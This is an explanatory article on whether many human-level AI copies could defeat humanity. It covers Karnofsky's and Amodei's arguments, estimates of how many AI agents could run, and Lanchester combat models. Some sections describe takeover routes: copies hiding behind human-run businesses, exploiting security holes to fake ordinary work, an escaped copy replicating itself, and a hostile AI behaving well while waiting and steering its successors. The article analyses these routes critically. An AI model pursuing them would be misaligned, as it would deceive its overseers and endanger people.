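# When numbers beat quality in contests between AI agent populations and humans

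## The argument that many human-level AI copies could overpower humanity

The argument is that AI systems about as capable as a skilled person could win a conflict with humanity if enough of them ran at once and worked together. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set it out in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Most earlier writing about AI overpowering humanity concerned machines far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The essay considers only whether AI systems could succeed, not why they might try.

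An AI copy is one running instance of a trained AI model, and many copies of the same model can run at once. A copy that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, is an AI agent. The agent population is all the agents running at one time that could take part in a given contest. "Human-level" means able to do what a skilled person can do through a computer, about as well. Quality is what one member of a side can achieve in a given time, so it includes speed as well as skill.

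A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one side to impose its will on all the others. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. For example, an attack that ruined both civilization and the attacker would leave nobody in control.

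### Karnofsky's premises

The scenario begins with a single AI system that can do anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Karnofsky assumes it arrives around 2036 and adds that a later date would only make the numbers larger.

Training a human-level AI system takes far more computing power, or compute, than running one copy of it, much as Microsoft spent vastly more on developing Windows than any user spends on running it. A developer that has just finished training therefore has enough hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky estimates that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute needed to train and run such a system. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the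 world's working-age population.

Karnofsky thinks the initial population of AI copies could quickly grow into the billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. Copies that do skilled work can earn money to buy or rent more hardware. They can also research ways to run more copies on the hardware they have, and the extra copies can then do more of the same research.

The copies must also act together against people. The essay supports this step least, by design, since Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then follows the consequences. In a footnote, he says the copies would have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. This explains how they could communicate, but not how copies in different companies, working for different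 users, would come to share an aim or trust one another.

The copies then need property where they can run servers and factories, do research and build robots or weapons, safe from being shut down. Karnofsky calls this an "AI headquarters." From there they could mass-produce military equipment, break into computer systems worldwide until they control or disable most other people's equipment, or develop something like a bioweapon. At this point, Karnofsky writes, "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

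The "human-level" copies Karnofsky imagines have skills like those of unusually highly paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. In a later interview, which Rob Wiblin and Keiran Harris published in 2023 as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, the copies are "as capable as the most capable humans." Few people have those skills. In a contest over computer security, for example, the copies would face the world's security specialists rather than its five billion people of working age, and they could outnumber the specialists long before they outnumbered humanity. This strengthens Karnofsky's argument, but it also means the argument depends on the copies' expertise as well as their number.

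### From superintelligence to collective superintelligence

The older argument owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers": it improves its own design, hacks software across the world, manipulates people, makes a fortune, out-plans every human opponent and invents weapons that overpower existing militaries. In this argument, a single system could overpower humanity through the superior quality of its thinking alone.

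*Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's notes on the book, cites the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Karnofsky tells anyone who doubts what "smart" could achieve to forget about it, because the whole case for concern holds even if AI never exceeds a human. Wiblin regrets that this "sheer numbers argument" has had so little attention. But the argument assumes that a large gain in headcount brings a correspondingly large gain in power, which closely resembles the assumption Davis rejects.

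Bostrom's book also connects the two arguments by distinguishing three ways for an intelligence to exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". None of its members needs to be smarter than a person. *Superintelligence 5*, the same group's notes on this chapter, explains that such a system improves when it gains members or when its members organize themselves better.

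According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closer to collective superintelligence than to speed or quality superintelligence, but Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups. A population of AI copies a tenth the size of the human workforce would not qualify through size alone. It would have to be far better organized than people are. There are some grounds for expecting this, since Bostrom notes that digital minds could share memories and that duplicates of one mind could have well-aligned goals.

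Collective intelligence also has limits that speed does not. The work must divide into parts that can be done at the same time, and the workers must spend effort communicating. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

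In his book, Bostrom imagines a "MegaEarth" so populous that, at one Newton or Einstein per 10 billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive at once and new technologies would appear very quickly. A reader commenting under the same notes replies that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people, and that today's far larger population has not produced a thousand Mozarts. The reader argues that scientific work can scale but the ability to recognize and spread its results cannot. Other readers think progress has slowed because earlier scientists made the easier discoveries. Either problem would limit what an extra hundred million AI researchers could add, though better organization could fix only the first.

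### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more recent version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks what a national security advisor should think if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, either by military means or through influence and control. He does not consider such a choice inevitable, or even probable from first principles.

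Amodei shares Karnofsky's premise that the resources used to train the model can afterward run millions of instances of it, which can work separately or together as human colleagues would. His premise about quality is very different. Amodei assumes that the copies exceed the best humans in most relevant fields and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, subject to delays in the physical world.

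The 50 million copies in Amodei's "country of geniuses" equal about 1% of the world's working-age population. If each copy takes ten actions for every human one, as Amodei suggests at one point, the country does as much work as 500 million people, a tenth of the human total. It would have to run at 100 times human speed to match that total. Any superiority over humanity as a whole therefore has to come from what each copy can do, so the scenario doesn't test the effect of numbers alone. The two essays are also not fully independent assessments of the danger, because Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

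### Bodies and servers

Karnofsky responds to the common objection that software has no body by arguing that AI systems could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. He argues that if a vast and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet tried to bring down civilization using only the internet, people would be right to worry. Amodei adds that AI systems could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars or speed up the development of robots, and that plenty of people already act on behalf of someone they have never met.

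These replies make it plausible that a population without bodies could do great damage, but holding power afterward is harder. Computers need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, and supplying them takes power stations, mines and truck drivers. An AI side that had killed or alienated the people who do this work would need perhaps many thousands of robots, or perhaps a million, to replace them. It might live off existing chips and scrap for years while it built them. Until then, it would still depend on scarce human labor, and more copies would not make up for the lack of it.

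People could also switch off the servers, which Karnofsky accepts would make things harder for the AIs. He also accepts that if their aims became obvious, people could drastically reduce the number of copies by attacking or shutting down the few places where most servers stand. Human populations have no comparable weakness. An appendix to the essay therefore describes how the copies might find safety first. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the authorities would see only a human business. Copies inside a company could exploit security holes to fake ordinary work while using its machines for their own ends. Once an AI headquarters had enough destructive power, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

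Rivalry between states might even lead a government to build the AIs' headquarters. A government that feared theft or a preemptive strike would have reason to build hardened AI sites with their own power supply, modeled on nuclear weapons laboratories, and outsiders would find such sites very hard to shut down.

Karnofsky argues that keeping human-level AI scarce would not remove the danger. If developers ran only a few copies, a lot of computing power would be available for other uses, which the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One escaped copy could hack into some servers, duplicate itself, recruit a few helpers and rent more hardware with money from what looked like a trading business.

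All of these routes depend on concealment, persuasion and skill at finding security holes. Numbers help with some of this, since a larger population can search more software for flaws, but each additional copy in a conspiracy might also expose it.

### Rivals and warning signs

One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems might hold each other in check. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power would not help if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. That is true, but whether they would is what's in dispute. Amodei gives a reason to expect the balance to fail: developers across the industry use similar training methods, which may fail in a correlated way, and the cost of training may leave the world with only a handful of base models. Even a small share of hostile copies might do great harm if the available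 technologies favored attack over defense.

Two copies with the same flaw may misbehave in the same way at the same time without helping each other. To cooperate, they must find each other and establish trust, and their overseers can use the same methods. If AI systems plot by email, an investigator can read the mailboxes, or pose as a fellow plotter and ask about the plan. Methods that let one AI verify another's intentions would also help people verify both. A scenario in which AI systems can easily read each other's intentions but people cannot needs an explanation for the difference.

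Karnofsky later gave this difficulty more weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be coordination problems, for instance among AI systems at different companies. He adds that if almost all of these systems were trying to take over, humanity would be in deep trouble even if their reasons differed.

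Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to succeed together, and a patient AI population would likewise avoid isolated, doomed attacks. In the 2025 interview, he goes further and says that the best strategy for a hostile AI might be to "do absolutely nothing," behave well, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Wiblin objects that a model that waits may be replaced by a successor that does not share its goals. Karnofsky agrees that this could create a deadline, and suggests that such a model might quietly try to influence how its successors turn out. Waiting therefore adds to a hostile population's numbers only if later models stay loyal to earlier ones.

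### What the hundreds of millions add

Even if an AI takeover is plausible, the hundreds of millions of copies in the 2036 scenario may contribute little to it, because labor is hard to deploy at scale. A manager at a commodity trading firm who received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions and decide who reports to whom before most of them could do anything useful. A million drones could watch a city with little coordination, but a thousand analysts and traders must do things in the right order and avoid undoing each other's work.

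Some partial answers are that research may divide into independent pieces more easily than trading does, that stronger AI systems could manage the rest, and that organizations would have had years of practice with weaker systems.

Time is a further constraint. Turning a design into a product requires prototypes, manufacturing, trials and often regulatory approval, and copies cannot speed up most of these steps by thinking harder. The first developer might have only six months to two years before competitors caught up. A government in that position might prefer to use its compute for surveillance, weapons or the next generation of AI rather than the broad scientific program that Karnofsky describes. Events would then depend heavily on what rival states did to each other, and a much smaller AI population in charge of the right military systems might matter more than a vast one doing research.

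Karnofsky's account of the single escaped copy supports the same conclusion. In it, the takeover begins with only that copy, which then has to build a large population.

### Which side has the numbers

Humans would outnumber the AI copies at first. On Karnofsky's figures, the first population of copies would have to grow ten- to twentyfold to match the world's working-age population. If numbers win contests, this is initially a reason to expect humans to win, and Karnofsky also applies the principle in humanity's favor. In the 2023 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he describes a good outcome as one in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones, much as law-abiding people keep criminals in check today. 80,000 Hours reports a similar view from 2025, that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won.

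Whether the advantage passes to the AI side depends on how many copies the world's hardware could run, how fast that number could grow, and how strength rises with numbers. That last relationship varies by task. Under the square law, a classic model of combat, doubling a side's numbers is worth as much as quadrupling its quality. But in a search for a single fact on the internet, a tenth helper adds almost nothing.

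The argument also depends on how many of the copies would act together. Suppose there are *H* people and *N* copies of equal quality, a share *s* of the copies joins an attack, and the rest help to defend. The attackers outnumber the defenders only if *sN* > *H* + (1 − *s*)*N*, or equivalently (2*s* − 1)*N* > *H*. If every copy joins, there need only be more copies than people. If three-quarters join, there must be more than two copies for every person. If half or fewer join, the attackers cannot outnumber the defenders, however many copies there are. If the copies that don't join stay idle instead of defending, *sN* has to exceed only *H*.

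## Estimates of how many AI copies could run

The number of AI copies that could run at once is the available computing power divided by the amount one copy needs. Both are hard to measure because companies publish little about their chips or the size of their models, and what one copy needs also depends on how much it has to do to match a person. Estimates for present hardware and the next few years range from about 100,000 to nearly 2 billion. They differ as much in what they count as one copy as in how many chips they assume.

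### Running time from training compute

Karnofsky puts the calculation behind his several hundred million copies in a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He counts compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 FLOP and that one copy needs about 10^14 FLOP for each second it runs. The compute that went into training would then pay for

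10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of running time, or roughly 300 million years.

This figure is a total amount of work, not the number of copies running at once. Hardware that took a year to do the training would need another year to do a further 10^30 FLOP, running about 300 million copies throughout. A larger cluster that finished the training in 100 days could run more than a billion copies at once.

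Karnofsky took both inputs from the range in Cotra's report, but away from the middle. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the compute the report expects to be available in 2036. He adds that the report's central assumptions together would give an even larger population at a later date. The more compute it takes to train human-level AI, the more hardware its developer must have, and the more copies that hardware can run. By the same reasoning, a developer that reached human level with little training compute would start with far fewer copies.

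Recent training runs have been much smaller than 10^30 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's hardware and economics, lists the training of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If running a copy took as much compute as Karnofsky assumed, 10^26 FLOP would be enough for only about 32,000 years of work. But present models take much less compute to run than he assumed. Estimating how much less requires some measure of how much work a copy does in a day.

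### Workers from tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the number of tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day with the number that a person could be said to "process" in a day's work.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first was based on computing capacity. From press reports, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running models. Those chips could do around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at an average of 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter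 for businesses that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

It then converted tokens into an equivalent number of people in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. That comes to around 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of 80 million people. The second used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks that take people a known length of time. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A full workday would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

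The second rate is 3 to 33 times the first because it measures how many tokens it takes to finish a piece of work, while the first is based on the assumption that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. A programmer hunting for a bug does much of the job without words, by recognizing a familiar error or remembering how the program fits together. A model has to write out more of this, and when it works as an agent it also uses tokens to write plans, try fixes, test them and start again. But GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think in the time the job takes. No single rate can therefore be right for every job, and the same chips could replace many more translators than programmers.

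The estimate depends just as much on the human activity used for comparison. At a typing speed of around 50 words a minute, each person would produce only 32,000 tokens a day, and OpenAI's chips would equal nearly 600 million workers. Epoch AI decided against counting written or spoken words because people think far more than they write or say.

Its median combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The upper end is about 750 times the lower, so the median is little more than a best guess at the order of magnitude. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI developers, but at most about a hundredth of the world's workforce. If that many digital workers could do the same work as humans, they would be overwhelming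 in a contest against AI researchers but negligible in one against all human labor.

Some earlier estimates divided the available compute by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would support only around 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a ratio of 60 to 70. The brain comparison is a fair guide only if AI needs about as much computation as a brain. At thinking speed, about 8 tokens a second, GPT-5 would need only 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second, at least 200 times less than the brain figure and at least 20 times less than Karnofsky's. At the most compute-intensive end of METR's range, it would need about 170 trillion, somewhat more than Karnofsky assumed.

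These rates can be used to redo Karnofsky's calculation for a recent model. For illustration, the compute in a training run of 10^26 FLOP could generate between 170 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, using Epoch AI's range of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. With 250 workdays in a year, this is 3 to 17 million years of human work at 240,000 tokens a day, or 100,000 to 5 million years at the rate based on METR's tasks. These figures show only the rough scale, because they combine a 2026 training run with a 2025 estimate of the compute per token for another company's model. They are also somewhat too high, because chips tend to run less efficiently when they serve many separate sessions than when they train a model.

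Even the top of this range is far below Karnofsky's 300 million. But a single training run is no longer a good measure of a developer's hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips that OpenAI used for running models in 2025, which made up less than half of its computing power, could do 10^26 FLOP in ten days and more than 35 times that in a year. A developer that already has chips to serve customers could therefore run a large population of copies even if training took less compute, whereas Karnofsky's method would suggest a small one.

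### Agents from memory chips

Memory, rather than computation, often limits the number of agents. To produce each token, a chip must load the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, along with a stored record of the session so far. Epoch AI models the time for each step as the computing time or the loading time, whichever is longer. Agents tend to have long sessions, so loading often takes longer, and each session's record also takes up memory that another agent could use. The fast memory that AI chips need is in short supply. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of it by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

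In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300 chips, a recent Nvidia design, could be equipped. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They counted one agent as a continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Epoch AI's research catalog, *Economic impact of AI*, gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time. The 50 million inhabitants of Amodei's "country of geniuses" fall within that range, so the hardware for that many agents may exist by about the date he gives, though not in one datacenter or under one owner.

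A full-time employee works about 40 of a week's 168 hours. Agents that ran nonstop would therefore work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model that anyone can download, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this figure the upper bound.

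These estimates are all upper limits. Delays in building data centers could keep some of the chips out of service beyond 2027, and developers need much of their hardware for training and experiments. Li and Bye assume in their revenue estimate that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. If only that share ran agents, there would be 7 to 34 million agents on the leading models.

Demand may also fall short. Li and Bye calculate that this 20% would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, while the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Either prices will drop or many of the possible agents will have no paid work. Demand matters less in a conflict than in business, because a government, or an AI population that had taken over the machines, could use idle chips without customers.

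### Copies against speed

The number of copies also depends on how fast each one has to run. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) calculates this for 1,000 chips of a kind that a leading developer might design for itself by 2027. Of each chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5, and Dean sets aside 1.8 for other purposes. The remaining 11 terabytes can hold the records of about 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens each, so the 1,000 chips would run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

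The operator could instead spread each instance of the model over ten chips and run only ten sessions on it at a time. This would leave 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but with 440 times fewer copies, total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

An AI population can therefore trade numbers for quality in a way that a human population cannot, by running fewer copies faster, but this greatly reduces the total work it can do. Fast copies make sense when a task is a long chain of steps and the result is urgent, as in responding to an attack on a computer network. If the work divides into many separate pieces, such as checking a million files, the larger, slower population would finish in less than a tenth of the time.

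Dean expects developers to choose something in between. He forecasts 300,000 copies doing AI research at one company in early 2027, rising to 600,000 by the end of the year, though his summary rounds this up to about a million. In early 2027 the copies would think about 20 times as fast as people, so at any moment they would do as much thinking as 6 million human researchers. Dean gives them only 6% of the company's compute because they also need hardware for experiments, which he expects to take 35% by late 2027. Beyond some point, running more copies would leave each with less compute for experiments.

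### What the estimates count

The estimates cover different hardware and use different units:

| Estimate | Hardware | One unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | One training run of 10^30 FLOP | A year of nonstop running | About 300 million |
| The same method with recent figures | One training run of 10^26 FLOP | A year of human work | 0.1 to 17 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | One person's daily work | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) |
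| Dean | 6% of one company's compute in 2027 | A copy many times faster than a person | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Li and Bye | Memory shipped worldwide, 2025–2027 | One session that never stops | Tens to hundreds of millions, or 1.9 billion with a cheaper model |

Li and Bye's figure counts sessions, which leaves out the agents' longer hours and higher speed. It makes sense to multiply that figure by 4.2 to include nights and weekends, and to multiply it again if the agents work faster than people. Epoch AI's 7 million already includes both, because it divides everything OpenAI's chips produce in 24 hours by what one person does in a workday, so multiplying it by 4.2 would count the nights twice.

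After allowing for this, the token and memory methods can be compared. Dean forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, about 200 times what OpenAI had for running models in 2025. If all of them ran models the way OpenAI's did, Epoch AI's method would give about 1.5 billion workers. This is two to ten times the 140 to 700 million that Li and Bye get from working hours alone, and including a modest speed advantage would close the gap. The agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because the 7 million figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

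A worldwide total also overstates how many copies any one side could run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The rest probably went to other developers, models that anyone can download, and non-language systems such as video recommenders. If only one company had human-level AI, it could probably outbid most other users for rented chips, since every extra copy would earn money. A government would more likely keep its copies on machines it controlled, for fear of theft. If several rivals had AI at about the same level, much of the world's hardware could end up running copies that defend against an attack rather than join it.

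### How fast the capacity grows

Present AI populations matter less if the capacity to run agents keeps growing at its recent pace. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with a new index of how well chips run agents, and found that this capacity grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The index, explained in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw computing power. Forecasts of the AI population based on raw computing power alone would have missed more than half of that year's increase.

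Epoch AI estimates that the world's total computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Both rates are higher than the factor of 2.25 a year that Dean forecast for the world's total through 2027.

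Capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year doubles about every five and a half months. At this rate, Karnofsky's first AI population would catch up with the world's working-age population in one and a half to two years. The AI systems would not need to earn money or do research for this to happen, as long as people kept building data centers as they do now. However, the growth rate is based on only one year of data, and shortages of memory or electricity could slow it.

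Better software also increases the number of copies. In a September 2026 report in *Economic impact of AI*, Emberson and Roodman found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a fixed budget can run thirteen times as many copies of the same quality each year. Part of this gain comes from better chips, so multiplying it by the growth in hardware would count some of the improvement twice. Developers also spend much of the saving on more capable models, so far fewer copies can run of the best model than of last year's.

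### The discount for work below human level

A count of digital workers does not show which jobs they cannot do. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 7 million counted them as workers only on tasks that AI could already perform, so OpenAI could not have used them to replace 7 million employees. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models Kelly Hong tested in November 2026 on real tasks from the institute's work met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

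The test covers one small research organization, whose work may be harder to hand over than most. AI copies that fall short of human level across a whole job are also evidently already replacing people on parts of it. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI published with the polling company Ipsos in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

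The size of the discount depends on why the copies fall short. If they eventually succeed but need ten times as many tokens, including failed attempts and checking, then the 33 to 171 million agents estimated for 2027 do the work of 3 to 17 million. If they cannot do one of the steps at all, no number of copies will complete the job, and output depends on how many people are available for that step. For example, if a human had to approve or correct each result, the output of a hundred million agents would be limited by the number of humans willing to do it.

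The discount may be especially large when human-level AI first arrives. Developers can often get better work from a model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts, so they will probably reach human level first with a system that uses an enormous amount of compute on each task. If that system needed 100 times as much compute as an ordinary agent, hardware that could run 100 million ordinary agents would run only one million copies of it. But prices for a given level of performance have recently fallen thirteenfold a year, and at that rate the same work would cost a hundredth as much in less than two years.

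## Mathematical models of numbers and quality in combat

The strength a population of AI copies could bring to a conflict depends on how strength rises with numbers. The best-known mathematical rules for this come from *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who wanted to explain why armies and fleets gain by concentrating their forces. Swordsmen mostly fought one against one, so even if a general sent twice as many men as the enemy to one part of the field, about the same number on each side would be fighting there at any moment. Soldiers with rifles can all fire at the same few opponents, who then face more fire than they can return. Lanchester's two laws describe these two kinds of fighting.

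### The square law

Let *A* and *B* be the numbers still fighting on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one fighter on each side puts opponents out of action. These rates measure quality. If everyone can fire at anyone, each side's losses depend on how many opponents are shooting:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Integrating both sides shows that

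*aA*² − *bB*²

stays the same throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, *A* can never fall to zero, so side *A* wins. Each side's strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. Panchev and Vitanov (2008), in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, point out that stopping an army *n* times as large takes more than *n*² times its quality, because at exactly *n*² the two sides destroy each other.

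Lanchester uses an example to show that numbers help a force in two ways, by adding firepower and by spreading the enemy's fire over more men. Suppose a man with a machine gun does as much damage in a given time as 16 riflemen. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen then takes 250 machine-gunners, not the 63 that firepower alone would suggest. Against an enemy of 1,000 riflemen, each of the 250 has four rifles aimed at him, so he lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman in the battalion would and does the work of four riflemen instead of 16.

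The law assumes that every fighter is in range of every opponent and switches to a new target as soon as the current one falls. It also assumes that targets are as easy to find when few are left as when there are many, that nobody retreats and that no reinforcements arrive.

### The linear law

Artillery often fires into an area without aiming at anyone in particular. The more opponents stand in the area, the more of them each shell hits, so a side's losses rise with its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

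d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

Dividing one equation by the other now gives *a* d*A* = *b* d*B*, so *aA* − *bB* stays constant. Strength is therefore quality times numbers, rather than quality times numbers squared. This version assumes the survivors remain spread over the same area, so they become harder to hit as their numbers fall.

One-on-one fighting also leads to the same law. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, explains that the number of duels at any moment equals the size of the smaller side, and the surplus members of the larger side wait their turn. Each side's losses are proportional to the number of duels, so the ratio of one side's losses to the other's depends only on quality.

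The two laws can predict different winners for the same forces. Suppose 100 fighters of triple quality meet 200 ordinary ones. Under the square law, the strengths are 3 × 100² = 30,000 and 200² = 40,000. The larger force wins, with √(40,000 − 30,000) = 100 survivors. Under the linear law, the strengths are 3 × 100 = 300 and 200. The smaller force wins, with (300 − 200) ÷ 3 ≈ 33 survivors.

A commander can sometimes choose which law applies. Lanchester imagines 100 machine guns facing 1,200 rifles at long range, where neither side can aim at individuals. The riflemen lose 16 men for every machine-gunner they kill, so they will lose if they stay where they are. If they advance until they can aim, they win even if half of them die on the way, because 600² is more than twice 16 × 100². *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) concludes that, in general, the more numerous side should bring all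 its units into the fight as fast as possible, while the better but smaller side should prevent a general melee.

### Concentration

Under the square law, 141 fighters can match two groups of 100 equals if they fight one group at a time. The 141 have a strength of 141², or about 20,000. Beating the first group uses up 10,000, which leaves about √10,000 = 100 fighters, enough to match the second group. If the two groups had joined, their strength would have been 200² = 40,000, about twice that of the 141. Under the linear law, it would take 200 fighters to match the two groups whether they fought together or separately.

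MacKay shows that splitting an army into *N* equal parts, which the enemy then meets one at a time, divides the army's strength by *N*. This reverses the earlier result if the 100 fighters of triple quality can catch the 200 in two separate groups of 100. They would have 82 left after the first fight and 58 after the second.

### Limits on how many can engage

The square law does not account for crowding. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* reports that the researcher Joshua Epstein objects to this, since in a real battle a larger force eventually runs out of room to use all its weapons. Epstein also objects that the equations assume a fight to the death, with no chance to withdraw or give up ground to gain time.

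Even a loose limit on how many fighters can fire at once can affect the outcome. Suppose the 200 ordinary fighters meet the 100 better ones where at most 100 on each side can fire, with the rest in reserve. All of the better fighters can fire but only half of the larger force can, and the two sides destroy each other. At any lower limit, the smaller side wins. If only 50 on each side can fire, it has 41 fighters left.

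Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, describe the same effect with a formula in which a side's firepower levels off as the side grows. Forces well below the size at which this happens follow the square law, and forces far above it follow the linear law. The very large populations in arguments about AI are the most likely to exceed that size. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay found that when a side's reserves exceed the force level at which it would withdraw, being able to deploy more fighters at once helps it more than being willing to accept heavier losses.

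A lopsided battle can also follow the linear law even when there is plenty of room. When a few excellent fighters face a huge crowd, they find targets everywhere, while most of the crowd has nobody to shoot at. MacKay shows that the smaller side then wins at least the early stages if it is much stronger under the linear law, even if it would lose under the square law. As the crowd thins out, the square law may apply again, and the smaller side may still lose.

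### Hidden fighters

The two sides need not fight under the same law. In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), Deitchman considers guerrillas who attack regular troops from hiding. The guerrillas, *A*, can aim at the troops, *B*, but the troops can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

The quantity 2*aA* − *bB*² stays constant, so the hidden side wins if 2*aA* is greater than *bB*². Here *b*, which may be tiny, is the rate at which one soldier firing blindly hits any particular guerrilla.

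*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* models an ambush of 100 people by 10, in which being hidden makes each attacker a thousand times as effective as each defender. With the attackers' effectiveness *a* = 1 and the defenders' *b* = 1/1000, the model compares 20 for the attackers with 10 for the defenders, so the attackers win and half of them survive. If both sides could see each other and fought equally well, the 10 would lose almost at once.

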